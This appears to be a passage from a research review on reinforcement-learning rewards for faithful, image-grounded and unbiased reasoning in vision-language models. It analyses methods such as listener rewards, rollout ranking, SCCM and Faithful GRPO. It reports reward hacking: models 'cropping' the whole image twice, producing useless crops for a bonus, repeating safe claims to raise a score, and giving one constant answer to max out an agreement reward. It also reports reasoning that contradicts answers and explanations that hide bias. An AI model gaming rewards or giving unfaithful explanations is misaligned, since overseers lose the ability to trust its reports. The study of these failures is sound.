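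r = format + 0.5 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5)

With proper format, a correct answer receives a reward of 1.7 if the reasoning brings the listener to p = 0.9, and 1.5 if p is 0.3. A wrong answer receives 1.2 at p = 0.9 and 1.0 at p = 0.3. The formula therefore gives some credit to sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, which outcome-only GRPO would penalize as heavily as bad reasoning.

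The reward had little effect on contradictions. On 5,139 pairs of images from newer generators, a text-only judge found contradictions in 10.1% of responses after ordinary GRPO and 8.3% after GRPO with the listener. Accuracy on the older ImageReward test rose only from 67.2% to 67.4%.

A different experiment gives the method's best result. Gambashidze and colleagues replaced the reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking" and measured accuracy again on the newer images:

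| Training | With its reasoning | With the replacement sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72% | 73% |
| GRPO with listener | 76% | 70% |

Each figure has a margin of 1.2 points. The ordinary model was just as accurate without its reasoning, but the listener-trained model lost six points, which means that its answers had come to depend on the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning tests faithfulness more directly than asking a judge whether the reasoning and answer agree. However, it doesn't show which statements mattered, and the replacement sentence may have lowered the listener-trained model's accuracy for other reasons.

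The listener is also a copy of the model that produces the reasoning, so it shares that model's blind spots. The reward directly measures only how plausible the reasoning is to the listener. Reasoning that misdescribes an image in a way that seems plausible to both models will therefore earn the full bonus.

### Ranking the correct rollouts

Jia and colleagues take the rollouts that reached the right answer and ask a judge to rank them. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, reads all of them together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. If K rollouts are correct, each one gets a raw score:

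s = (number ranked lower + ½ × number tied with it) / (K − 1)

The method then subtracts the average score of the correct rollouts. Suppose four rollouts are correct. The judge puts one in the top tier, two in the middle and one at the bottom:

| Rollout | Ranked lower | Tied | Raw score | Ranking reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 3/3 = 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
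| Third | 1 | 1 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0/3 = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The total adds 1 for the correct answer. Wrong rollouts get 0 and no ranking.

The effect is clearer after GRPO's normalisation. If the group has eight rollouts and the other four are wrong, an outcome-only reward gives all four correct ones an advantage of +1. With the ranking, the mean reward is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.56, so the advantages become +1.79, +0.89, +0.89 and 0. The model no longer learns from the worst of the correct rollouts, such as one whose answer contradicts its reasoning. The ranking also helps with easy questions. When all eight rollouts are correct, an outcome-only reward gives no training signal, but the ranking still gives the better ones higher rewards.

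In the main experiment, the ranking raised accuracy to 55.9%, compared with 53.6% for outcome-only training, and reliability-conditioned accuracy to 54.7%, compared with 47.4%. About 2% of correct answers contradicted their reasoning, a lower rate than before any training. On open-ended questions, both methods reached 44.7% accuracy, but the inconsistency rate was 2.7% with the ranking and 14.7% with outcome-only training.

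The exact scoring formula mattered little. Three other ways of turning the tiers into rewards all gave reliability-conditioned accuracies of at least 53.2%, well above the outcome-only result.

The ranking only compares correct rollouts with each other, so it can reward faulty reasoning. If only one rollout is correct, it has nothing to be ranked against and gets full reward even if it contradicts itself. If all the correct rollouts have the same fault, the judge can place them in one tier, and none of them loses reward. The method therefore depends on the model already writing some good chains. The judge also receives only text, so, like the consistency test, it can't check whether the top-ranked rollout describes the image correctly. Faithful GRPO, covered in the next section, also takes the image into account.

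### Why agreement should count only when the answer is correct

A model rewarded only for agreement can easily earn the maximum reward without learning to answer correctly. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a different kind of agreement, in which a model should give the same answer to an image and to a rotated copy of it. A model that always answers A, whatever the image or question, earns the maximum reward because its two answers always match, but its accuracy is zero if the correct answer is B.

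The same argument applies to reasoning. A model that writes "The answer is A" as its whole chain and then answers A can never contradict itself. Their method, ConsistRoll, closes this loophole by paying the bonus only when both answers are correct:

r = (1 if this answer is correct) + 0.5 × (1 if both answers are correct and match)

If the model is right with probability p₀ on the original image and p₁ on the rotated one, the expected reward per answer is (p₀ + p₁)/2 + 0.5 × p₀p₁. It rises whenever either probability rises, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no reward.

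In practice, the ungated bonus did not help, but it also did not cause the collapse that the proof describes, probably because the model was also rewarded for correct answers. Zou and colleagues compared overall averages across their benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ordinary GRPO scored 54.91, training on rotated images with no bonus scored 55.35, and the ungated bonus, which rewarded any agreement, scored 55.22. The gated bonus scored 57.45.

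Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of gate for agreement between reasoning and answer. Their model, R1-Reward, compares two responses to a question and decides which is better. During training, they found cases where its reasoning favoured the second response but it answered "1". They added a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check for such cases, and combined the rewards as follows:

Final reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

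Each term on the right is 1 or 0. A properly formatted response earns 2 if it is correct and consistent, 1.5 if it is correct but inconsistent, and 0.5 if it is wrong, whether or not it is consistent. If the consistency reward were simply added, a wrong but consistent response would earn 1, and Zhang and colleagues feared that the model would then put too much weight on consistency. Their main results measure how often R1-Reward picks the response that people prefer, so they don't show how much making the consistency reward depend on correctness improved the model's reasoning.

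ACRE breaks this rule by giving a reward of 0.3 for repeating a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues found that this led to slightly higher accuracy on MMVU than giving no reward (65.6% against 64.3%), while raising the reward to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 62.9%. They suggest that a little credit for stable reasoning helps while the other rewards steer the model towards correct answers. But those other rewards are absent when every rollout in a group is wrong. If two of four wrong rollouts repeat their answer, the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, and normalisation turns them into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, exactly as if the first two had been right. The bonus therefore has its strongest effect on the questions the model finds hardest, where it rewards repeating a mistake. A difference of 1.3 points on one benchmark is weak evidence that the bonus is worthwhile, especially given how much Zhao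 and colleagues' results varied between random seeds.

A gate on the final answer also has a drawback, since it gives no credit to sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. In Huang and colleagues' analysis of an existing model, Video-R1-7B, 18.4% of responses on MMVU fit this pattern, while only 2.5% combined flawed reasoning with a right answer. The listener reward can credit sound reasoning even when the model's answer is wrong, because it depends on whether the reasoning supports the correct answer. It still gives no reward to a model that writes an empty reasoning chain, unless the listener can answer from the image alone.

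### Steps, scores, rubrics and rankings

Methods that use a judge differ in what they ask it to do. Jia and colleagues compared three kinds of judgement in otherwise identical training runs. All the percentages are averages over the five benchmarks:

| Reward added to correctness | Judging needed for eight rollouts | Accuracy | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.6 | 47.4 |
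| Step-level: true or false for each step, then averaged | A one-word verdict on every step | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Single score from 0 to 1 for each rollout | Eight written assessments | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Ranking of the correct rollouts | At most one written comparison | 55.9 | 54.7 |

The step-level reward model takes little compute to run because it doesn't write an assessment. It gave the worst result of the three judges, even though it was the only one with access to the image. Jia and colleagues think that the model in training soon wrote chains unlike those the reward model was trained to score. The reward model also scored the reasoning without the final answer, so it couldn't detect a mismatch between them. And because the step scores were averaged, one false step in a chain of ten lowered the score by only a tenth of a point.

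Single scores worked much better but needed a separate assessment of every rollout. They also depend on the judge keeping the same standard from one call to the next. To test the judge's consistency, Jia and colleagues took eight rollouts for each of 500 questions and had the judge assess them four times. The average variance of a rollout's reward was 0.026 with single scores and 0.016 with rankings, a reduction of about 38%. Part of that reduction may arise because the ranking reward for a wrong rollout is always zero and so can't vary.

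Two other differences confound the comparison between scores and rankings. The ranking judge received the correct answer, and the single-score judge did not. A single score could also raise a wrong rollout's reward by as much as one point, while the ranking applied only to correct rollouts. Some of the ranking's advantage may therefore come from excluding wrong rollouts and not from comparing rollouts side by side.

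A rubric, or written list of criteria, can make a judge's standard more explicit. The single-score judge in this experiment used a general rubric that described what deserved 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 and included instructions to consider logic, calculation, completeness and honesty about uncertainty. More elaborate rubrics give richer feedback, but Jia and colleagues point out that such rubrics also require a great deal of judging and don't change as the model in training does. A model trained on fixed criteria may learn to satisfy their wording without reasoning any better.

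*SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses that risk by discounting scores that look unreliable. It trains a reward model to give one score to a whole chain of thought. For each question, it sets a trust weight by comparing the reward model's scores for rollouts that reached the right answer with those for rollouts that did not. If the reward model gives higher scores to the reasoning behind wrong answers, its scores for that question probably deserve little weight. The method also gradually reduces the reasoning reward during training, so that the more accurate correctness reward dominates towards the end.

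The trust weight is a sensible safeguard against a judge that is badly wrong about a question. It can't identify a single contradictory chain among several good ones that reached the same answer, because it is based on the answers. The gradual reduction of the reasoning reward is harder to reconcile with Jia and colleagues' results. In their outcome-only run, contradictions increased mainly late in training, when this schedule supervises the reasoning least. A developer who adopts the schedule should measure consistency at the final checkpoint, not only while the reasoning reward is still strong.

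## Reinforcement learning and accuracy about the image

A chain of thought can be fully consistent with its answer and still describe things that are not in the image, such as the invented X-ray in earlier examples. A reward for correct answers and consistent reasoning doesn't penalise this, because nothing in that reward depends on the image. *Evidence-RL* proves more generally that, for a given question and response, a score computed from the text alone carries no information about what the image shows, however capable the judge is. In practice, a judge can learn about the image indirectly, for example from a checklist written by someone who has seen it.

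Long reasoning chains probably make the problem worse. *ReGround* (2026) describes a "visual grounding decay", in which a model's attention to the image narrows as its own text accumulates, and it comes to rely mainly on language priors. The paper uses the spread of attention over the image as a proxy for grounding. Outcome-only reinforcement learning does not counter this decay.

### Corrupting the visual steps

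Some models can crop part of an image, enlarge it and add the crop to their chain of thought. Their training typically rewards correct answers, proper format and the use of crops regardless of what they show. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how much the crops affect the answers of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. In one test, they replaced each crop with a wrong part of the image that barely overlapped the original crop, kept the text, and had the model answer again. In a second test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o put a mistake into the text.

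These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on V* Bench, which asks about small objects in high-resolution photographs. The last row is for a model that Liu and colleagues trained with their own reward, SCCM.

| Model | Mistake in the text | Wrong crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Model trained with SCCM | −17.80 | −3.66 |

Wrong crops made no statistically significant difference to DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner. On HR-Bench, which uses even larger images, they changed average accuracy by less than one point.

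The comparison between text and crops is not quite fair. GPT-4o changed every mention of the correct value to the same wrong option, so the altered text almost forced a wrong answer. With a wrong crop, the model still had the original image and everything it had written about the real crop. The real crop could therefore have influenced the answer through that text, and this test would not have detected it. The experiment does show that the crops had little direct influence once the model had written the text.

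Liu and colleagues also measured the quality of the crops. Relevance is the share of responses in which GPT-4o judges that the crops support the model's answer. Sufficiency is the share in which GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crops alone. Pixel-Reasoner answered 87.4% of the V* Bench questions correctly when it used crops, but its crops were relevant in only 26.2% of those cases and sufficient in 41.0%. GPT-4o's judgements matched human annotations about 90% of the time on this benchmark.

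SCCM stands for "sufficient-component cause model", and it rewards crops that contain enough evidence and little else:

Reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × (average crop size in the group / crop size in this rollout)

Crop size is the number of image tokens that the crops add to the chain, and the ratio cannot exceed 2. Suppose three rollouts about the cardiologist add 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Dividing the average, 200, by each count gives ratios of 2, 1 and 0.67. If the smallest crop cuts off the badge, its sufficiency is 0 and it earns no bonus, while the other two earn 0.5 and 0.33. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, tests sufficiency by trying to answer from the crops, so no one has to mark the correct region in advance.

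Liu and colleagues compared four rewards from the same starting point. All figures are percentages on V* Bench, and the last column gives the total area of the crops relative to the image:

| Reward | Relevance | Sufficiency | Cropped area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 20.0 | 28.8 | 15 |
| With a bonus for using crops | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8 |
| SCCM without the size ratio | 25.7 | 58.1 | 199 |
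| SCCM | 61.3 | 75.9 | 4 |

Rewarding the model for cropping made its crops nearly useless, because any crop earned the bonus. Without the size ratio in the reward, the model also exploited it by "cropping" the entire image twice. Even the full reward worked much better for single objects than for relations between objects, and only 28.9% of responses to spatial questions had relevant crops.

SCCM improved the evidence far more than it improved the model's use of it. Replacing the crop with a wrong one lowered accuracy on V* Bench by 3.66 points, or seven of the 191 questions. Replacing it with random noise lowered accuracy by 3.14 points, which was not statistically significant. The average changes on HR-Bench weren't significant either. The model's answers also became more sensitive to mistakes in the text than Pixel-Reasoner's. Across models and tasks, Liu and colleagues found no consistent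 relationship between these measures and accuracy, so better crops didn't reliably lead to better answers.

### The three rewards in Faithful GRPO

Liu and colleagues rewarded the crops but not the sentences. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) also rewarded the sentences and their agreement with the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models to answer questions about spatial relations. They first trained the models on about 45,000 chains of thought from a larger model, in which each step gives the coordinates of a box around the region it describes. They then used reinforcement learning on about 49,000 questions, with five rollouts for each.

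The ordinary task reward is half for a correct answer and half for proper format. Three further scores measure the reasoning:

- **Consistency (R_C)** is 1 if a text-only judge finds that the answer follows from the reasoning, and 0 otherwise.
- **Sentence grounding (R_S)** is the share of visual claims that are accurate. A program removes sentences of planning or hedging. A judge with the image, the question and the preceding sentences then marks each remaining sentence as correct, incorrect or free of visual claims.
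- **Box matching (R_G)** compares the model's boxes with annotated ones, for the training questions that have them.

Suppose the model writes: "Let me look at the woman. She is wearing a white coat. Her badge reads 'cardiologist'. She is holding an X-ray. So she is a doctor." The first and last sentences make no claim that needs checking against the image. Two of the other three are accurate, so R_S is 2/3. If the answer is B, R_C is 1.

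For box matching, an algorithm pairs the model's N boxes with the M annotated boxes in the way that gives the best total score:

R_G = (sum of the scores of the matched pairs) / max(N, M)

A pair's score is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together, minus penalties for distance between their centres and for different proportions. For example, the model might draw three boxes when only two are annotated. If two of the three match with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, R_G is (0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5, so drawing extra boxes lowers the reward.

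Box matching by itself is a poor check of an explanation. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) points out that a model gets the same reward for the final box even when its reasoning names a different object. Faithful GRPO partly fixes this, because the sentence judge also checks whether a box contains what the sentence describes.

As with the gated consistency rewards described earlier, R_C and R_S count only when the answer is correct.

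### Constraints in place of bonuses

A bonus for good reasoning lets the model trade one thing for another, for instance by accepting more invented details in return for more correct answers. Kancheti and colleagues instead set minimum levels for the three scores:

Maximise E[R_task] subject to E[R_C] ≥ 0.95, E[R_S] ≥ 0.95 and E[R_G] ≥ 0.7

E is the average over responses. (The paper's list of settings gives 0.65 for the last threshold.) To train towards these targets, the method gives each constraint a multiplier λ, which acts as its current weight:

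L = E[R_task] + λ_C(E[R_C] − 0.95) + λ_S(E[R_S] − 0.95) + λ_G(E[R_G] − 0.7)

Training alternates between changing the model to increase L and changing the multipliers.

GRPO works with advantages, so the method has to turn L into one advantage for each rollout. It normalises each score within the group first and combines the results afterwards:

A = A_task + λ_C A_C + λ_S A_S + λ_G A_G

The order matters. Suppose four rollouts all give the correct answer in the proper format, so A_task is 0 for each. There are no boxes, and both remaining multipliers are 1.

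| Rollout | R_C | R_S | Advantage if added, then normalised | Advantage if normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 | +0.80 | +1.99 |
| Second | 1 | 0.8 | +0.57 | +0.58 |
| Third | 1 | 0.7 | +0.34 | −0.84 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.8 | −1.71 | −1.73 |

Consistency scores vary much more than grounding scores in this group. When the two are added before normalisation, the differences in consistency outweigh those in grounding, and training reinforces the third rollout even though its descriptions are the least accurate. Normalising each score separately before adding them makes training discourage that rollout.

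Kancheti and colleagues also argue that separate normalisation preserves a score that is identical for every rollout in a group. It can't, because subtracting the mean reduces such a score to zero with or without separate normalisation. Separate normalisation can also give a difference of 0.01 in R_S as much weight as a difference of 0.2, even if the smaller difference comes from a mistake by the judge.

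After each batch, the method updates every multiplier:

New λ = λ + 0.05 × (target − observed average)

The weight λ_C must stay between 0 and 5. Suppose it is 1.0 and the batch's correct answers have an average consistency of 0.74. The new value is 1.0 + 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.74) = 1.0105. If consistency stayed at 0.74, the weight would double in about 95 updates. It falls far more slowly. Even with perfect consistency, it drops by only 0.0025 per update, so going from 1 to 0 would take 400 updates.

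### Results and ablations

Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 training steps, while the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. This is the same drift that Jia and colleagues found with other data. Faithful GRPO started from the same model. These are the final averages over seven spatial benchmarks, as percentages, with GPT-5.4 judging the reasoning in place of the judge from training:

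| | Ordinary GRPO | Faithful GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent responses | 26.1 | 1.7 |
| Accurate visual sentences | 72.7 | 86.0 |
| Correct answers | 65.2 | 67.2 |

The abstract gives the first figure as 24.5%, but the body of the paper gives 26.1% throughout.

Consistency improved greatly. Grounding also improved substantially, but about one visual claim in seven is still wrong. On MindCube, a benchmark that requires combining several views of a scene, the share of accurate sentences rose only from 37.3% to 60.1%. Accuracy improved on five benchmarks and fell on two, and MindCube accounts for more than half of the average gain. On three of the seven, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B still did better by answering directly, without reasoning.

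The ablations compare different ways of using the rewards:

| Method | Accuracy | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Added: (accuracy + accuracy × R_C + format × R_G) / 3 | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Multiplied: (accuracy × R_C + format × R_G) / 2 | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Separate normalisation, R_C only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
| Separate normalisation, all three, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3 | 1.1 |
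| Full method, with changing multipliers | 67.2 | 1.7 |

Simply adding the rewards removed most of the inconsistency and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference too small to mean much. This may be enough for a developer who mainly wants reasoning and answers to agree. Fixed multipliers gave slightly better consistency than changing ones but 0.8 points less accuracy, so the elaborate update rule contributes less than separate normalisation does.

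The case against multiplying is weaker than the table suggests. Under a multiplied reward, a correct answer that contradicts its reasoning earns nothing for being correct, which should strongly discourage contradictions. Zhao and colleagues used a similar rule, and it preserved consistency on ordinary training data. The box term may have interfered here, or the run may have been unlucky.

The added and multiplied versions also omit the sentence reward, so neither is directly comparable to the full method. The ablations report only accuracy and inconsistency, so they don't show how much of the grounding gain came from the sentence reward and how much from the boxes.

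The grounding judge is another weakness. The paper refers readers to a comparison with human annotations, but the validation it describes covers only the model that marks answers as right or wrong. Uppaal and colleagues' experience with a similar sentence-by-sentence check suggests that average rates are more trustworthy than individual verdicts. Because R_S is a share, a model can also raise it by repeating safe claims. In one published example, the trained model states in four successive sentences that there are three giraffes. The instructions are unclear about repetition, since they require the judge both to accept accurate restatements and to skip repetitions.

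### Training with the evidence hidden

A model can describe a picture accurately and still answer from habit. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, tried to prevent this by training on three versions of each image:

| Version | For the cardiologist's photograph | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything is visible | B, doctor |
| Evidence hidden | A mask covers the badge | "Unknown" |
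| Something else hidden | A mask covers part of the corridor | B, doctor |

The third version stops the model from learning that any mask means "unknown". To build about 100,000 images of this kind, a language model lists the things a question depends on, and a detector finds them in the picture.

The model outputs bounding boxes, reasoning and an answer. Its reward depends on the answer, the format, and how well the boxes overlap the evidence and avoid irrelevant regions. When the evidence is hidden, the reward penalizes any definite answer, and it penalizes the correct one most because the model could only have guessed it or relied on what it expected to see.

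Xu and colleagues tested the model on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. It gave a correct answer with a wrong box in 5.6% of cases, compared with 11.0% for DeepEyes and 11.6% for GRIT, another model that combines boxes with reasoning. When they masked the marked evidence, it declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes and 46.1% for GRIT. Their conclusion that the model's correct answers depend on the visual evidence is too strong, because when they replaced the whole image with a different one, the model still answered 38.6% of the questions.

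Their ablation measures how well the boxes match the marked evidence while also requiring a correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Box score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 52.5 |
| Fine-tuning on original images | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning on all three versions | 2.9 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with ordinary answer and format rewards | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| Full method | 35.5 | 60.8 |

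The last step adds the reward for "unknown" and the reward for good boxes together, so it can't show which of them helped. The results cover boxes and answers, and none of the three rewards scores the sentences of the reasoning, so a model could satisfy all of them while writing a poor explanation.

Hiding evidence can also teach too much caution. With the badge covered, a white coat in a hospital is still some reason to think the woman is a doctor, but the training penalizes that inference. *Evidence-RL* includes a case of the same problem, in which the model was given a blank image and asked whether the mass of a cement truck was 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. It replied that it could not tell from the image.

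### Methods from the second half of 2026

*Evidence-RL* uses the comparison of blurred regions described earlier in its reward, so that a correct answer gets a higher reward when it depends on the evidence. In one example, two rollouts correctly answer that a vehicle has four wheels. The first relies on the assumption that there are two at the front and two at the back, as on any car. The second identifies one at the front, two at the back and a spare. The first gets a reward of 0.11 and the second gets 0.78, whereas a reward based only on correctness would be the same for both.

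In a controlled comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, training for correctness gave an average of 61.2% on nine benchmarks, and adding the evidence reward gave 73.8%. The gain over the untrained model was 11.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored only 47.2% on HallusionBench, a test of whether answers follow the image or the model's expectations, while the much older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.6%. Some of Qwen3.5-9B's gain may therefore come from correcting a problem with how it answered.

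*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the text using a checklist for each question. Gemini 3 Pro, given the image and a reference answer, wrote about 353,000 criteria for 50,248 training examples, covering accuracy about the image, reasoning and compliance with the instructions. During training, a verifier checks the response against one criterion at a time, without access to the image. It can still catch some visual errors because the criteria contain facts about the image, but it will miss errors that no criterion covers. For example, a response that invents an X-ray is not penalized if no criterion mentions one.

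When the verifier finds the sentence that satisfies a criterion, the method credits only the text up to the end of that sentence. This targets the reward more precisely than giving every word the same advantage, but a first sentence that invents an X-ray still gets credit when the second accurately describes a badge. Tian and colleagues report better benchmark results than with GRPO on answers alone, especially on questions that need knowledge or visual reasoning.

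*RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) detects the steps in a reasoning chain where the model draws on the image again and gives those steps more of the final reward, without a checklist or an extra reward. Three models gained 6.1 to 6.5 points on HallusionBench over their fine-tuned starting versions, and the method also did better than GRPO. It directly addresses the drift in long chains, but a step that draws on the image and misreads it also gets credit if the final answer is correct.

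These methods are newer than Faithful GRPO, and two of them use stronger base models. But their main results are benchmark scores for answers, which don't establish that any of the methods produces more accurate or consistent explanations.

### Faithfulness or accurate, coherent text

Faithful GRPO does not reward a model for passing any direct test of faithfulness. Its three reasoning scores can't distinguish a model that used the badge from one that cited the badge but relied on the white coat.

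*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) derives this limit for models that write a plan and then control a robot. It proves that if each stage of a model's output follows from the earlier stages as the model's design intends, the written trace must be consistent. A consistent trace can still be unfaithful, however. Training for consistency can therefore remove traces that are certainly unfaithful, but the remaining ones may or may not be faithful. The fall from 26.1% to 1.7% is progress, because about a quarter of the responses had contradicted themselves, but whether the other three quarters were faithful remains unknown.

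The gain in accuracy doesn't prove that faithful reasoning leads to better answers, although Kancheti and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. Like Jia and colleagues' ranking, the extra scores also provide a training signal when every rollout in a group is correct, which could improve the model even if its answers didn't depend on its written reasoning. A more direct test would be to replace the reasoning, as Gambashidze and colleagues did with their listener-trained model, and see whether accuracy falls.

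DeFacto and Evidence-RL come closer in one respect, because they change the image and reward the right response to the change. But they make the answer, rather than the explanation, more dependent on the evidence. When Evidence-RL applied its reward to the whole chain of thought, the chains on counting questions averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 when the reward applied only to the answer. Asked how many beds were in a picture, the model wrote "The beds" and then "2". The reward was an average over the words of the chain, and connecting words depend little on the image, so the model dropped them. Average accuracy was almost as high as before, but the model gave hardly any explanation.

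Testing an explanation requires hiding the region the model cites and measuring how far support for its answer falls. DeFacto instead hides a region marked by people, and Evidence-RL hides one taken from existing object labels, so both tests can miss a model that relies on one part of the image but cites another. Faithful GRPO's reasoning chains already contain the coordinates needed to test the cited region.

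## Reducing stereotyped and biased justifications

Developers who train a model to write fewer biased justifications may have any of three aims:

- Independence: the answer does not depend on the irrelevant feature.
- Clean wording: the explanation does not appeal to a stereotype.
- Disclosure: if the feature did affect the answer, the explanation says so.

A model whose answers are fully independent of stereotypes and biases has no such influence to disclose. Training rarely removes all of that influence, and when some remains, reducing biased justifications can conflict with keeping explanations faithful.

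### How clean wording can hide a bias

Suppose a model answers "nurse" for the photograph of the cardiologist, but "doctor" for a copy in which an editor has given her a man's face and changed nothing else. Different kinds of training could lead to these results:

| Training | Answer for the woman → for the man | Explanation for the woman | Aims met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nurse → doctor | "She is a woman working in a hospital, so she is a nurse." | Disclosure |
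| For clean wording | Nurse → doctor | "She is in a hospital corridor, where nurses often work." | Clean wording |
| For disclosure | Nurse → doctor | "I chose nurse because she is a woman, which is not evidence of her job." | Clean wording and disclosure |
| For independence | Doctor → doctor | "Her badge reads 'cardiologist'." | Independence and clean wording, with nothing to disclose |

The untrained model's explanation is offensive, but readers can tell from it that the model might answer differently for a man. Training for inoffensive wording removes this warning without changing the model's answers, so the explanation becomes less faithful, even though many judges would score it higher.

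A filter that rejects every mention of gender would also reject explanations that disclose a gender bias. The scoring rule therefore has to distinguish between explanations that cite gender as evidence for an answer and those that report that gender influenced it. Training data can't teach disclosure if the developer supplies the verdict, as ILLUME did for immoral images, because the model then makes no decision whose influences it could disclose.

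### Guessing occupations from faces

In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision–Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) studied the reasons models give when a picture contains almost no evidence. They used 420 cropped photographs of adult faces, 30 for each of 14 combinations of race and gender. They tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and LLaVA families. The prompt told the models to choose from 32 occupations, including "homemaker" and "criminal", despite the limited context.

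The models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "criminal" and "business owner" more often for men. They gave the first two labels to Indian women more than to women of any other race. Asking for reasons weakened some of these patterns but did not remove them, and the changes could easily be due to chance. For "criminal", the count fell from 8 to 5.

The stated reasons also differed between groups. Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited a smile as a reason to call one man an engineer and one woman a homemaker. The models often mentioned markers such as "African American", "Indian", "turban" and "hijab", but rarely comparable markers for other groups. Qwen2.5-VL-3B called one man in a turban a criminal and linked the turban to gangs, while LLaVA-1.5-13B cited a turban as a reason to choose the label "homemaker".

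These examples show two kinds of biased justification. The stereotype in the turban explanation is open, so a reader can reject it. The explanation about the smile looks harmless until the reader compares it with the one given for the other person. Desai and colleagues suggest that such reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations. That is plausible, but the two photographs show different people, so something other than gender may explain the different answers. The researchers also analysed the reasons by reading them, without counting how often each kind occurred.

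Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a model calling one person a teacher, a homemaker and a data analyst as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, but the prompt had asked for three occupations. No label was correct for any face, so the study can't show whether the models would ignore race and gender when the picture contains real evidence of the person's job, such as a badge.

### Mixing debiasing and reasoning data

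*FairReason* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training models to answer questions that tend to draw out stereotypes: ordinary fine-tuning, distillation from reasoning written by a stronger model, o4-mini, and reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each method used about 3,000 questions. GRPO did best on VLBiasBench, a test of social bias in vision-language models where higher scores are better. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 0.35 to 0.54 and InternVL3-8B's from 0.38 to 0.54.

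The researchers then varied the share of debiasing samples in a training set that otherwise contained reasoning problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. The last two columns are scores on mathematics problems with diagrams:

| Share of debiasing samples | VLBiasBench | Geometry3K | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 70.0 | 53.2 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 66.0 | 49.0 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 63.5 | 47.0 |
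| 40% | 0.81 | 60.5 | 45.5 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 56.0 | 41.0 |

Pan and colleagues recommend the 20% mix, or about one debiasing sample to four reasoning samples. They report that it cut stereotype scores by 10% and kept 88% of the model's original reasoning accuracy. The 88% matches the MathVerse results, where accuracy fell from 53.2 to 47.0. The 10% doesn't match the table, where the score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. That is a 5% gain, or 18% fewer errors if the score is the share of correct answers.

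The label "Original" is also misleading. The 0% row appears to describe a model already trained on reasoning problems, because the same row for distillation has a much lower Geometry3K score, 51.0. The table therefore compares two training mixes and leaves out the untrained model. It still supports the more modest conclusion that a fifth of the data gave most of the improvement on the bias test. However, it also lowered the score on each mathematics test by about six points, which is a large loss for a gain of 0.04 on VLBiasBench.

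Pan and colleagues scored only answers, so they did not measure clean wording or disclosure. Their results are indirect evidence about independence, since a model that relies on stereotypes will get more of these questions wrong. But a model could answer every question correctly and still write a stereotype in its reasoning, particularly since outcome-only reinforcement learning tends to make a model's reasoning less consistent with its answers.

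### Giving more weight to counter-stereotypical examples

Another remedy is to train on images that go against the model's bias. Cheng, Guo and colleagues, in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (2025), generated about 60,000 images of people for 18 social concepts, such as "compassionate", "good student" and "earning money". Each concept appears with every combination of two genders, two age groups and seven races.

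They measure bias with a quantity called skew. For a concept *c* and a group *a*:

Skew = log (share of group *a* among the images the model labels *c* / share of group *a* among the images that really are *c*)

Suppose half the nurses in a dataset are women, but women make up 80% of the people the model labels as nurses. The skew is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for women and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for men. A fair model would have a skew of 0 for both.

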